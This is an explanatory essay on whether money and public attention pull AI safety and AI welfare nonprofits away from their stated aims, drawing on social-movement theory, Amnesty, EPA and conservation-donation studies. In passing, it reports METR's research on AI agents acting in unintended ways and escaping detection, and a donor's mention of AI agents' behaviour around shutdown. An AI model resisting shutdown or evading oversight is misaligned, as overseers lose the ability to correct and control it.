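# How advocacy incentives shape the agendas of AI safety and AI welfare organisations

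## What are these organisations, and when has an agenda drifted?

AI safety organisations are nonprofits that try to reduce the harm artificial intelligence could do. Many of them worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. AI welfare organisations, of which there are very few, ask whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection. Some organisations of both kinds only do research, while others lobby legislators, organise protests or spend money on elections. Nearly all of them depend on donations, and those that campaign also need attention from journalists, voters and politicians. They could therefore end up working on the issues that attract money and attention, whether or not those issues matter most.

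### The organisations and who pays them

Research nonprofits produce evidence for others to act on. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and wealthy individuals pay for nearly all of this work. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it free use of their models. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and builds tests of what models can do, lists its larger donations on its public *Funders* page. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since 2022, more than 95% of the total for donations listed with an amount. Epoch AI also does contract work for AI companies, including Google.

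In the United States, a research body of this kind is usually a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that this phrase has no precise threshold, but many charities can choose a numerical limit instead. Each year, they can then spend 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying tax-free, plus 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Spending on appeals to the general public to press for legislation is limited to a quarter of the charity's overall lobbying limit. A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore put $250,000 into lobbying, including at most $62,500 for public appeals.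 Research, nonpartisan analysis and discussion of broad social issues that leaves out specific legislation generally do not count as lobbying, so a charity can discuss a danger more or less freely but must limit what it spends on lobbying for a bill to address it.

Policy groups exist to talk about legislation, and many choose a different legal form, the 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, such a group may lobby as its primary activity and may also do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. Donors generally get no charitable deduction, and their names generally stay private. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded in late 2023 by former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, is one of these groups. It refuses money from for-profit corporations and chooses to name some of its donors, including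 the philanthropic organisations Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network.

Grassroots campaigns recruit members of the public. PauseAI, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, began as a group of volunteers and has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024. PauseAI US is a separate organisation. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, its founder describes setting up both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) "action fund", which can take more than a year and a half, and using a sponsor's charitable status in the meantime to apply to foundations. There is a good legal reason to set up both early, because a charity that loses its status for lobbying too much cannot then requalify as a 501(c)(4).

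The sums going to grassroots AI safety groups are small. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants, published a recommendation of $200,000 for PauseAI US. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded such a group, and the post is partly an appeal for money, but the figures above don't contradict the claim.

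Election committees known as super PACs may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions, as the Federal Election Commission confirmed in *AO 2010-11* (2010), so long as they spend independently of candidates and give them nothing directly. They must report their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that a reported donor may itself be an organisation with undisclosed backers, so the original source of the money can stay hidden. Many political operations therefore combine a 501(c)(4) with election committees. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with several committees attached, and it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the contribution of Anthropic, the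 developer of the Claude models, at $40 million, twice what the company had given by June. Carson, the president of a policy group that takes no corporate money, also speaks for Public First and is a leading figure in its election network, which takes a great deal of corporate money.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller operation, has raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Its backers include teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. By Gage's count, pro-regulation super PACs spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, while industry-friendly committees spent $27.9 million.

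AI welfare has no comparable apparatus. The clearest example of an AI welfare organisation is Eleos AI Research, a 501(c)(3) charity that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or be "moral patients", meaning beings whose interests count morally. It also tries to build a field of study, for instance by planning a workshop for legal scholars. On its donation page, *Eleos AI Research Inc*, individual donors explain why they give. One writes that they thought of AI as simply a tool until recent evidence about how AI agents behave, including around shutdown.

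### The three layers of an agenda

An organisation's agenda is what it works on, and it has three layers. The message is what the organisation talks about in public. The demand is the law, rule or change of conduct it asks for. The spending is how it uses its resources, including the time of staff and volunteers.

The layers can differ a good deal within one group. Pull The Plug's *About Us* presents a British grassroots movement worried about the effect of AI on "our industries, our communities, and our environment". The group demands that the government fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide, and that it carry out their decisions on AI. Its staff work on a universities campaign, a national demonstration and support for existing campaigns against data centres. A reader might take it for an environmental or labour group from its message alone,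 or for a democracy group from its demand alone. The difference isn't improper, but it means that a claim that an organisation "has moved to" a new issue is incomplete without saying which layer moved. Moving half the budget is a much bigger change of direction than adopting a new slogan.

### Drift, displacement, capture and professionalisation

Mission drift is a gradual change of agenda that the organisation's stated aim does not justify. It can happen without bad intent or any single decision. PauseAI's registered goal, for example, is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI". It would have drifted if its volunteers came to spend most of their time opposing data centres because of their water use, and nobody in the organisation could explain how this related to catastrophic risks.

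Goal displacement is more specific. It happens when an organisation's own survival or growth replaces its original aim. The founder of PauseAI US describes pursuing large grants as a game that one gets better at with time. The group has to pursue grants before it can do anything else, so the effort is not a sign of displacement. Displacement would begin if the group started choosing campaigns because they made good grant applications.

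Mission capture happens when an outside party, usually a funder, changes an organisation's agenda to suit its own priorities. A clear example would be a policy group dropping its demand for stricter company liability because an AI company that donates to it objected. METR and Americans for Responsible Innovation have rules against company money that help protect them from this. Supporters and allies can also capture a group. The policy writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, opposes building a popular AI safety movement because he thinks it is "likely to be captured by reductive overtones" and to end up with misguided proposals.

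A funder can also shape a field without changing any group in it, by choosing which groups to fund. Sociologists call this channelling, and it is easy to confuse with capture. Epoch AI relies heavily on one donor, but its researchers could still be doing exactly the work they would have chosen anyway, and the donor's influence may be on how much of it they can do.

Professionalisation is the shift from volunteers and members to paid, credentialled staff. PauseAI wrote on an earlier version of its donation page that it could not yet afford full-time workers and that with readers' money "we can professionalize and have a bigger impact". That hope is reasonable, and professionalisation is not itself a kind of drift. It is on this list because the need to fund salaries may cause drift.

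### Why a changed agenda is weak evidence

Organisations can have good reasons to change their agendas. METR's, for example, has changed as AI systems have advanced. It used to concentrate on measuring what AI agents could do, and has since added research on whether agents might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would detect and contain this. Its mission statement once listed finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI systems would probably be able to do at some point. METR removed that item because AI systems can now do it. An unchanged agenda also proves little, since a group may keep working on an old issue because its donors like it, long after the evidence has begun to favour other issues.

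An organisation may also take up a popular issue to advance its original goal. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This approach broadens the group's message without changing its demand. Climate campaigners did something similar when they linked global warming to traffic pollution, which people can smell.

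Critics suspect that the new recruits will change the demand. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, expects passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem to overwhelm any alliance with wider anti-AI groups, and cites the water use of data centres as a point on which the two sides already disagree. This prediction about coalitions is not yet evidence about any particular one.

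Campaigns against data centres show how hard it can be to tell strategy from drift. By Gage's tally, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. A campaigner who fears advanced AI might join such a campaign because fewer data centres would slow progress towards dangerous systems. Another might join because the issue draws crowds. Both could hand out identical leaflets, so telling them apart would take other evidence about their reasons, timing and money.

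### What counts as mattering most

Judging whether a group has left the most important problem requires knowing which problem that is, and informed people disagree. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. Taken at face value, a risk of that size would outweigh almost any harm AI does now. But these figures are expert judgements about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check them against. People who accept the figures can still disagree about how much weight to give future generations against workers and children today. AI welfare adds a harder dispute about whether AI systems can be harmed at all. Health charities are easier to assess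 because researchers can at least count the deaths from each disease.

A fairer standard is to compare an organisation's conduct with its own stated priorities, and to use outside measures of harm where they exist. This avoids accusing a group of abandoning a cause it never took up. For example, the campaign-finance tracker Gage draws on lists both Public First and Guardrails Alliance as "pro-safety". But according to Gage, the Public First network holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while Guardrails Alliance belongs to a faction that sees the problem as who controls the technology, so Guardrails Alliance would not be drifting if it said little about extinction.

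The standard is harder to apply to broad aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it addresses "current harms, national security concerns, and emerging risks", and it is hard to think of an AI campaign that would fall outside that. The result can also depend on which wording of an aim is used. On its donation page, Eleos AI Research describes its aim as understanding and addressing the potential wellbeing of AI systems, whereas in its entry with the research training programme MATS, *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, the aim is to ensure that their interests are "appropriately taken into account". A public campaign would fit the second wording better than the first. Organisations can also rewrite their aims after their agendas change, so the useful comparison is with what a group said before the change.

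Some critics say that a few rich donors pull AI safety groups towards extinction risk and away from the harms AI is already causing. Others say that seeking public support pulls the groups away from extinction risk and towards whatever voters already dislike about AI.

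## Why would money and attention change what a group works on?

Both charges assume that whoever supplies a group with money and attention gains some influence over its agenda. The best-known account of how this might happen is resource-mobilisation theory, which the American sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald developed in the 1970s, when many US campaign groups were hiring paid staff and raising money by post. They argued that movements rise, fall and change with their supply of money, labour and attention more than with the size of the grievances behind them.

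### Resource-mobilisation theory

In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, McCarthy and Zald (1973) argued that paid officials, foundations and government were taking over jobs that movement members used to do. Until then, most sociologists had explained movements by saying that people suffered, came to share a belief about the cause, and banded together. McCarthy and Zald thought that few American organisations fitted this explanation.

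McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, illustrate the point with Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, organised the groups of pensioners that lobbied for it. It did so after the legislation had reached Congress and the doctors' association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. Older people needed money for medical care, but the need alone had not produced an organisation.

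The theory starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson posed in 1965. A movement that wins a new law usually wins it for everybody, including people who did nothing to help, so a self-interested person has reason to leave the effort and expense to others. Organisations still need money, so McCarthy and Zald sort people by what they contribute as well as by what they believe. Adherents agree with a movement's goals, constituents give an organisation money, time or other resources, and bystanders only watch. An organisation spends much of its effort turning adherents into constituents and keeping them.

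They also distinguish beneficiary constituents, supporters who would gain directly if the movement succeeded, from conscience constituents, who would not. A black southerner who gave money to a civil-rights group was a beneficiary constituent, while a white northerner who gave was a conscience constituent. AI welfare organisations rely on conscience constituents, since their donors are human and the beings these organisations hope to protect are not. The distinction fits extinction risk less neatly, because a donor who fears extinction would benefit from preventing it, as would everyone else alive.

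McCarthy and Zald call all the organisations that pursue one movement's goals a social movement industry. These organisations compete for supporters with each other and with other causes, churches and entertainment. Donations come mostly from spare money, and wealthy people have most of it. McCarthy and Zald infer that a cause whose beneficiaries are poor will tend to get organisations if it has rich sympathisers, and may get none if it doesn't. Money could therefore channel a movement's work by affecting which groups exist in the first place.

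### Dependence on distant donors

McCarthy and Zald assume that a movement organisation acts "as though organizational survival were the primary goal" and pursues other goals only when its survival is secure. Because this is an assumption, their theory is not evidence that goal displacement happens. It is more useful for working out what a group would do if survival came first.

Several of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses concern "isolated constituents", who support a group without meeting its other supporters. Someone who answers a fundraising letter can switch to another cause more easily than someone who has friends at a local chapter. McCarthy and Zald therefore expect income from isolated supporters to be less stable, and expect a group that depends on them to spend a larger share of its money on advertising. They also expect its donations to vary, like spending on inessential goods, with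 the time of year and the donor's bank balance and mood.

Money can change a group's agenda because donors have trouble seeing the results for themselves. Someone who buys a faulty kettle soon notices, but someone who pays for a reform that will help strangers learns about the result mainly from the press and from the group that asked for the money. McCarthy and Zald, drawing on the economist Gordon Tullock, point out that donors' view of a group's work need not match what it achieves. A group can therefore raise more money by choosing a goal that appeals more to donors, without getting any better at achieving it.

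McCarthy and Zald expect competition to encourage slick packaging and appeals to self-interest, but they also expect new groups in a crowded field to choose narrower goals, because groups compete for money mostly with those that resemble them. George Wiley, for example, seems to have presented the National Welfare Rights Organization as a group for black welfare recipients partly because other civil-rights organisations were already working on related issues. On this theory, some groups will do better with an unpopular issue that has a few loyal backers than with the most popular one.

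Some movements rely much more than others on isolated supporters. *Soc 924*, a reading guide for a University of Wisconsin course on social movements, summarises McCarthy's study of the two sides in the American abortion conflict. The anti-abortion side had little money but many volunteers and church support, while the pro-choice side depended on contributions from scattered donors. Another study in the guide, of the right-wing John Birch Society, found a similar tension inside one organisation. Its national office needed money and professionals, while its local groups needed activists with projects they believed in. People who sent money to the national office did not necessarily care about the local projects.

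A large foundation's staff can question a group about its work in a way that someone who donates in response to a letter cannot, but the foundation can also withdraw a large part of the group's budget in one decision. The hypotheses about isolated supporters therefore apply better to groups with thousands of small donors than to those with one or two large ones. McCarthy and Zald warn that they drew their propositions mostly from American organisations of the left, and they call the article "a partial theory".

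### What the critics dispute

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes and riots. They thought leaders who respond to unrest by building permanent organisations waste the short time in which disruption works, and then need resources from the powerful to keep those organisations going. If they are right, a group's agenda has already changed once its leaders start recruiting dues-paying members, whatever the issue.

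The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins assessed this argument in a 1983 review of the field. He agreed that disruption brings success and that people can organise it without a formal organisation, but he disagreed that formal organisation necessarily makes it harder to mobilise people. He wanted a model that combined resources, organisation and political opportunity with the older emphasis on discontent, and he thought a group's capacity to mobilise depended mainly on how well it had organised itself.

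Doug McAdam's history of the black civil-rights movement, *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), challenged the theory on a case it was meant to explain. McAdam traced the movement's strength to black churches, black colleges and local chapters of the NAACP, the oldest large civil-rights organisation, and to a growing belief among black southerners that change was possible. Money from white liberals and foundations came largely in response to protest already under way. According to the University of Wisconsin guide, Marshall Ganz later studied two unions that tried to organise Californian farm workers between 1959 and 1966. The United Farm Workers succeeded and its better-funded rival failed, and Ganz credits the winners' better information, their motivation and the way they made decisions.

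According to the guide, some of the 1977 article's hypotheses "are clearly wrong, others are quite useful". McCarthy and Zald had conceded in 1973 that neither their approach nor the older one was adequate alone. By the time of Mayer's *Social Movement Research in the United States* (1991), scholars were proposing various ways to merge the two.

Most of this criticism is about where movements come from and why they win, so it does less to weaken the narrower claim that a group that depends on donations will attend to what its donors like. But McAdam's case does limit that claim, because a movement with its own churches and colleges has labour and meeting places that no distant donor controls, and can therefore risk disappointing outsiders.

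### When survival changes the goal

The idea that organisations come to serve themselves is older than resource-mobilisation theory. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist and former socialist, made the case in *Political Parties* (1911), based mainly on Germany's Social Democratic Party. He argued that a mass party cannot be run by public meeting, so it appoints full-time officials. Ordinary members come to depend on these officials, who acquire skills, contacts and information that the members lack. Because the officials earn their living from the party, they have reason to avoid anything that might lead the state to suppress it, including the revolution it was founded to bring about. Michels called the rule of the few over the many in such organisations an "iron law of oligarchy".

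Zald and Roberta Ash replied in 1966 that the process is common but not inevitable. Movement organisations also split, merge, disappear or become more radical, depending partly on how they recruit and what they want. Zald and Ash proposed that a group is better protected from pressure to change its goals if it demands a lot from its members and aims to change individuals rather than society. An organisation that anyone can join for a small fee has to follow public feeling, or it will lose members.

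A later study in the University of Wisconsin guide supports them. Verta Taylor used archives and interviews with 57 activists to follow American campaigners for women's rights from 1945 to the 1960s, when the public had little interest in the subject. A small, exclusive and centralised group of highly committed women kept the movement going and later connected the suffrage campaign with the movement of the 1960s. A group can therefore hold on to an unpopular goal for decades, but it may have to stay small, which is a serious disadvantage if the goal requires legislation soon.

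### Competition for public attention

Attention runs short for different reasons than money does. In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. A problem first exists without much public notice, though experts may already be alarmed. Some event then brings it to wide public attention, and people are optimistic about solving it. They gradually learn what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up, and then their interest fades. Finally, the problem gets only occasional notice for a long period, though the agencies and programmes created when interest was highest often carry on working.

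Because of this cycle, the amount an issue has raised for a campaign group is a poor guide to what it will raise later. Donations and press calls are most plentiful near the peak of interest, which is also when a group is likely to be deciding whether to hire staff for the issue. If interest then drops, the group still has to pay those salaries, which gives it a good reason to look for another alarming issue.

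In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that problems compete for space in a limited number of places, such as newspapers, legislative committees and foundation budgets, each of which can hold only so many at once. They objected to treating each problem as if it had its own life cycle. A problem is more likely to win a place if it is dramatic or new, or if it fits well with what powerful people already care about. People also compete over how to describe each problem. A group that cannot get its problem noticed under one description can try another, which is much easier than changing what it does.

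Popular issues appear to crowd out others more in Hilgartner and Bosk's argument about attention than in the economics of donations. New donors can increase the total amount of money, but a committee that uses its only hearing of the month on one harm can't use it on another. A group can also save money it raised on one issue and spend it later on a different one.

### When a popular issue can pay for an important one

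Suppose a group has 100 units of money and two years to work, and spends everything it has each year. Each unit spent on issue A, the more important one, produces 10 units of benefit and attracts 0.5 units of new income for the following year. Each unit spent on issue B, the more popular one, produces only 2 units of benefit but attracts 1.5 units of new income. These numbers are invented to show what the choice depends on.

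| Plan | Benefit in year 1 | Money for year 2 | Benefit in year 2 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in both years | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| B, then A | 200 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| B in both years, because the money cannot move | 200 | 150 | 300 | 500 |

Starting with the popular issue is the best plan if the group can then spend the money it raises on the important one, and by far the worst if it cannot. In the first year, the last two plans consist of the same campaign on B, so an outsider could tell the sound strategy from the mistake only by knowing whether the group could later spend the money on the other issue.

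Being free to move only some of its units from B to A helps the group less than one might expect. Each unit moved adds 8 units of benefit, and the third plan needs 1,000 more units of benefit to match steady work on A. The group therefore has to move 125 of its 150 units, or five sixths, to break even. If it could move only half, it would get 1,100 units of benefit, compared with the 1,500 it could have had by ignoring B.

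Several things could keep the money going to B. Donors may earmark their gifts, or they may give without conditions and then leave when the group changes its focus, which is the danger with McCarthy and Zald's isolated supporters. The staff hired for B may know little about A and not want to learn. Political contacts probably carry over to a new issue more easily than public enthusiasm does, since a legislator who trusts a group on one bill may listen to it on another.

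Over four years, if money can be moved freely, the best plan is to spend three years on B and only the last on A. This produces 4,325 units of benefit, against 1,875 for steady work on A. More fundraising is the better choice in every year but the last, and few organisations know which year that will be, so one that followed this rule honestly could put off its main work for ever. It would look the same as a group that had forgotten its purpose, even if nobody in it had made a selfish decision.

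In practice, the switch should come earlier. Income from B will probably fall as the public tires of it, and A may have a deadline. Harm that a group could have prevented this year may be impossible to undo later, even if the group has much more money by then.

### Evidence from human-rights groups

Human-rights organisations offer a good test because they claim to care about abuses everywhere, and researchers can compare their output with independent measures of repression. Local movements seeking their help are also under pressure. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Bob studied the Zapatista rebels in Mexico and the Ogoni, a small ethnic group in Nigeria's oil region. Both won foreign support while other movements in the same countries received almost none.

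Bob treats the support as an exchange. The chapter *Power, Exchange, and Marketing* explains that most staff of international organisations care deeply about their causes, but their organisations also worry about survival and growth. They look for partners who suit their existing issues and will reflect well on them. The Ogoni movement wanted political autonomy and also protested against discrimination, economic exploitation and pollution from oil production. Bob's chapter *From Ethnic to Environmental Conflict* describes the movement's rise from obscurity to wide support abroad, and its title refers to the change in how the dispute appeared. Causes with a worldwide following, such as environmentalism and human rights, give local movements what Bob, in *Transnational Marketing and World Politics*, calls "different names for old injuries".

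A movement can give the same injury a new name and keep all its demands, but Bob thought the pressure often changes more than the message. In an earlier article, *Merchants of Morality* (Foreign Policy, 2002), he argues that groups often reach the limelight by distorting their principles and alienating the people they represent. Two successful cases can't show how often this happens. Stewart, reviewing the book in *Bob, Clifford. The Marketing of Rebellion*, adds that Bob never quite separates a movement's marketing from the luck of having a charismatic leader. International organisations also follow one another and prefer movements that are likely to succeed, so it is hard to say what their help achieved.

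Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Transnational Information Politics*. They counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty International, the largest human-rights organisation, issued about individual countries between 1986 and 2000. They compared the output on 148 countries with each country's severity of state violence, deaths in armed conflict, national wealth, military strength, US military aid and other factors. To measure press interest, they counted *Economist* and *Newsweek* stories about human-rights abuses.

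Amnesty's coverage overlapped more with repression than with war deaths. It issued the most press releases about the United States (136), followed by Israel and the occupied territories (128). Sudan had the deadliest war of the period, with about 1.26 million deaths by the estimates Ron and colleagues used, but it is on neither of Amnesty's lists of most-covered countries. Of the ten countries with the deadliest conflicts, only Rwanda is on either list. But war deaths are not a fair measure of Amnesty's own priorities, because its mandate concerned civil and political rights and it began reporting on abuses in war only in 1993. The repression scores are a better measure. Colombia, Peru, Turkey and India rank high for both repression and coverage, although Afghanistan, Somalia and Myanmar were very repressive and are missing from the lists.

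The statistical models are more favourable to Amnesty. With the other factors held constant, one extra point on a five-point scale of state violence went with about 25% more background reports and 80% more press releases. One more news story, averaged over the two magazines, went with about 24% more press releases but no detectable increase in background reports. Richer countries also drew more press releases.

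The media result is less solid than those percentages make it look. The effect on press releases disappears in one of the alternative models that Ron and colleagues tried, and some other models show an effect on background reports too. The influence also ran both ways. In a month-by-month comparison, press releases and news coverage each helped to predict the other, as one would expect if journalists were using Amnesty as a source.

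Interviews with staff suggest that Amnesty followed media attention partly by choice. One executive said that "the press couldn't give a rat's ass about Mauritania", so the organisation would not put out a press release on it. Around 1993, after internal critics complained that long reports on obscure countries got little response, Amnesty began to issue more press releases and fewer background reports. Other staff defended the attention to powerful states by arguing that smaller countries copy them, a reason based on impact rather than income. A few were uneasy, and one claimed that Amnesty's work on Afghanistan declined when Western journalists left. Rodgers (2009), in *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?*, found that both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, the second-largest group, had adapted their structures and advocacy to the tastes and routines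 of the global media.

These numbers are weaker evidence for Bob's account. If skilful local advocates attract foreign attention, countries with more local organisations should receive more of it, but Ron and colleagues found no such effect in their main models. This is a weak test, because the number of organisations doesn't measure how well any of them presents its case.

One manager at Amnesty's American section said the group raised money by reporting on abuses in high-profile countries, then spent a portion of it on places few donors had heard of, though the manager did not say how large that portion was. Amnesty could do this because it took no money from governments and decided for itself where to work. The big relief agencies depend heavily on governments and international bodies, whose contracts typically name the country where the agency must spend the money. These agencies therefore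 have little freedom to move money raised for a televised war to a worse war that isn't televised.

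## Did environmental groups follow public attention or the size of the harm?

Researchers could compare Amnesty's output with a single score for repression. Environmental harms are more varied, and it is hard to say whether a polluted river is worse than a slightly higher risk of cancer. In the 1980s, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make such comparisons across everything the agency might work on.

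### Expert rankings and public concern

In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, set up a task force of about 75 managers and specialists to compare the environmental problems that remained despite existing controls. Its report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987. The task force listed 31 problems and had four groups rank them, one each for cancer risk, other health risks, ecosystem damage, and "welfare" losses such as damaged materials or poor visibility (Morgenstern 1987, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*). It never combined the four rankings, and no problem came near the top of all of them. The data had so many gaps that Morgenstern, whose office published the report, called the result expert opinion rather than objective analysis.

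In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a task force member, compared these rankings with national polls from 1984–86. The table combines his comparison with Morgenstern's account of where the EPA put its effort.

| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | Public concern (rank out of 15) | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High (1st) | High |
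| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health, low otherwise | Medium (6th) | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium overall | Medium (7th) | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low otherwise | Low (10th) | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health, low otherwise | Low (11th) | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low (15th) | Low |

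Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. Allen thought people worried more about a danger if it was dramatic, if someone had imposed it on them and if there was a culprit. Hazardous waste fits that description, while indoor air pollution comes from familiar things people like having in their homes. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health.

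The public's priorities may still have been reasonable. The task force deliberately left out whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily and how fairly it was distributed. A leaking dump can do severe damage to one town and still rank low nationally, and someone who cares about fairness could reasonably put it first. The task force also ignored how easily each risk could be reduced, so its ranking could not show where an extra dollar would do the most good. Some risks may have looked small because the EPA was already working hard on them. Morgenstern thought this was true of industrial water pollution but not of waste sites, where current risks seemed low even without a long history of effort.

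Public pressure and legal limits on the EPA both contributed to the mismatch. GAO, the auditing body of the US Congress, pointed out that the EPA worked under about a dozen separate laws, which left it little freedom to move effort from one problem to another. The EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air pollution, and another agency had the main responsibility for consumer products.

*Unfinished Business* gives an idea of the incentives environmental campaign groups faced, although it was about the EPA, a regulator, and did not examine any group's agenda. In 1987, a group campaigning on toxic waste had a worried public and a government programme it could press to do more, while a group campaigning on indoor air had neither, even though the experts thought indoor air was the greater danger to health. The polls cannot show whether environmental groups followed public concern about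 waste or helped to create it.

Public concern can also change. Allen thought global warming ranked low partly because people were unfamiliar with it, and that concern was already rising. A group that took up the climate in 1987 because of the experts' view might have had to get by on little money for some years before the public came to share that view.

### Which animals attract donations

Wildlife charities offer a more direct test, because biologists classify species by their risk of extinction and donors often choose which animal to support. *Human preferences for species conservation* (Colléony, Clayton and colleagues, 2016) studied 10,066 people who "adopted" animals at the Paris zoo between December 2013 and February 2015. Donors could choose among 29 named animals and give any amount. The zoo presented the scheme as support for conservation in the wild. The study measured each species'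 charisma by how often people in France searched for it on Google.

Charismatic species attracted more adopters, but how endangered a species was had no detectable effect on the number of adopters or the size of their gifts. The Scandinavian lynx, whose species is not threatened, attracted 999 adoptions, while the critically endangered greater bamboo lemur attracted 345. Donors were also more likely to pick an animal whose given name came early in the alphabet, apparently because the website listed them in that order. This probably helped Aramis the jaguar, the most popular animal.

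People who chose less charismatic animals gave slightly more each, which Colléony and colleagues took as a possible sign of stronger commitment. But their statistical model explained only 0.2% of the variation in gifts, and the larger gifts fell far short of making up for the smaller number of adopters. People gave about €84 per adoption for the griffon vulture and €60 for the jaguar, but the jaguar raised almost 18 times as much in total.

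These donors may not be typical. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, nearly as many had bought the adoption as a present as had bought it for themselves, and people buying a present have good reasons to choose an appealing animal such as a jaguar. But government funding may follow a similar pattern. The review article *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites work by Bellon in which a threatened species' popularity online had more effect on its US federal funding than its official priority rank did.

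A charity does not have to accept its donors' tastes as fixed. In *Increased conservation marketing effort has major fundraising benefits*, Veríssimo, Vaughan and colleagues examined two schemes that featured different kinds of animals. One was the adoption programme of the US branch of the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), with 97 species and data from 2007 to 2011. The other was a campaign for 100 mammals, including rodents and bats, run by EDGE, a Zoological Society of London programme for endangered species with few close living relatives.

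Volunteers ranked the animals' appeal from photographs. Appealing species did better at both WWF and EDGE. At WWF, unlike in Paris, threatened species also did better than the others. At EDGE, a species attracted far more interest if staff had chosen it as one of ten "focal" species to promote, or if it appeared on an early page of the website.

Veríssimo and colleagues then used the EDGE data to predict how promotion would affect the ten least appealing mammals. Making them focal species would multiply the number of potential donors by about 15, and doing both that and moving them to the first page would multiply it by nearly 26. With enough promotion, an unappealing species could attract on average 60% more potential donors than an appealing species that got none, but the appealing species always attracted more when both were promoted equally.

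This is the best evidence that conservation groups have more freedom than they sometimes claim, but it is weaker than the large multipliers make it look. The EDGE figures count clicks on a "Support EDGE" button in 2008, and not everyone who clicks goes on to donate. Nobody ran the promotion the model describes. The multipliers are also large partly because rodents and bats drew almost no support without promotion. Veríssimo and colleagues add that gains on this scale would require new donors, since existing ones seem to have a fairly fixed amount to give.

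A charity can also use a popular animal to raise money for less popular ones. Nautilus describes how a team under the ecologist Joseph Bennett modelled this idea for New Zealand. The best plan gave priority to species that were both charismatic and genetically distinct, so that the money they attracted could also help other species in the same habitats. In the earlier worked example, a popular issue pays for an important one only if the money can move between them. Shared habitat partly meets that condition here, because money given for the kiwi can also help other species, even if the donor cares only about the kiwi.

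### The Sierra Club and immigration

Donors who choose from a list of animals have little say over the rest of a charity's work, but a single very large donor may have much more. The best-known example in American environmentalism is the Sierra Club, a conservation organisation with about 750,000 members in 2004. In the 1990s some members wanted the club to call for lower immigration because they believed population growth was damaging the American environment. In 1998 the members voted 60% to 40% to stay neutral. In 2004 three candidates who wanted immigration limits stood for the board and lost heavily.

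Between these votes, the club's charitable foundation received two anonymous donations, $47.9 million in 2000 and $53.6 million in 2001, according to tax forms described in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Candidates Fault Sierra Club Finances* (2004). Each was more than double what the foundation had raised from all donors in any of the previous four years. The candidates suspected that the anonymous donors were behind the leadership's fierce opposition to them.

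*The Man Behind the Land* (Weiss, 2004) identified the donor as David Gelbaum, a mathematician who had made a fortune in hedge funds. Gelbaum denied "calling the shots" at the club or playing any part in the election, but said he had told its executive director, Carl Pope, in 1994 or 1995 that if the club came out against immigration "they would never get a dollar from me".

The threat is known from Gelbaum himself, and the size of his later gifts from tax records. The claim that the threat determined the club's policy is an inference, although critics often present it as fact. A column in Noozhawk (2012), for example, says the $100 million came with a "string attached". According to Weiss, Gelbaum made the threat at least five years before the big gifts, when he was a substantial donor but not yet the largest.

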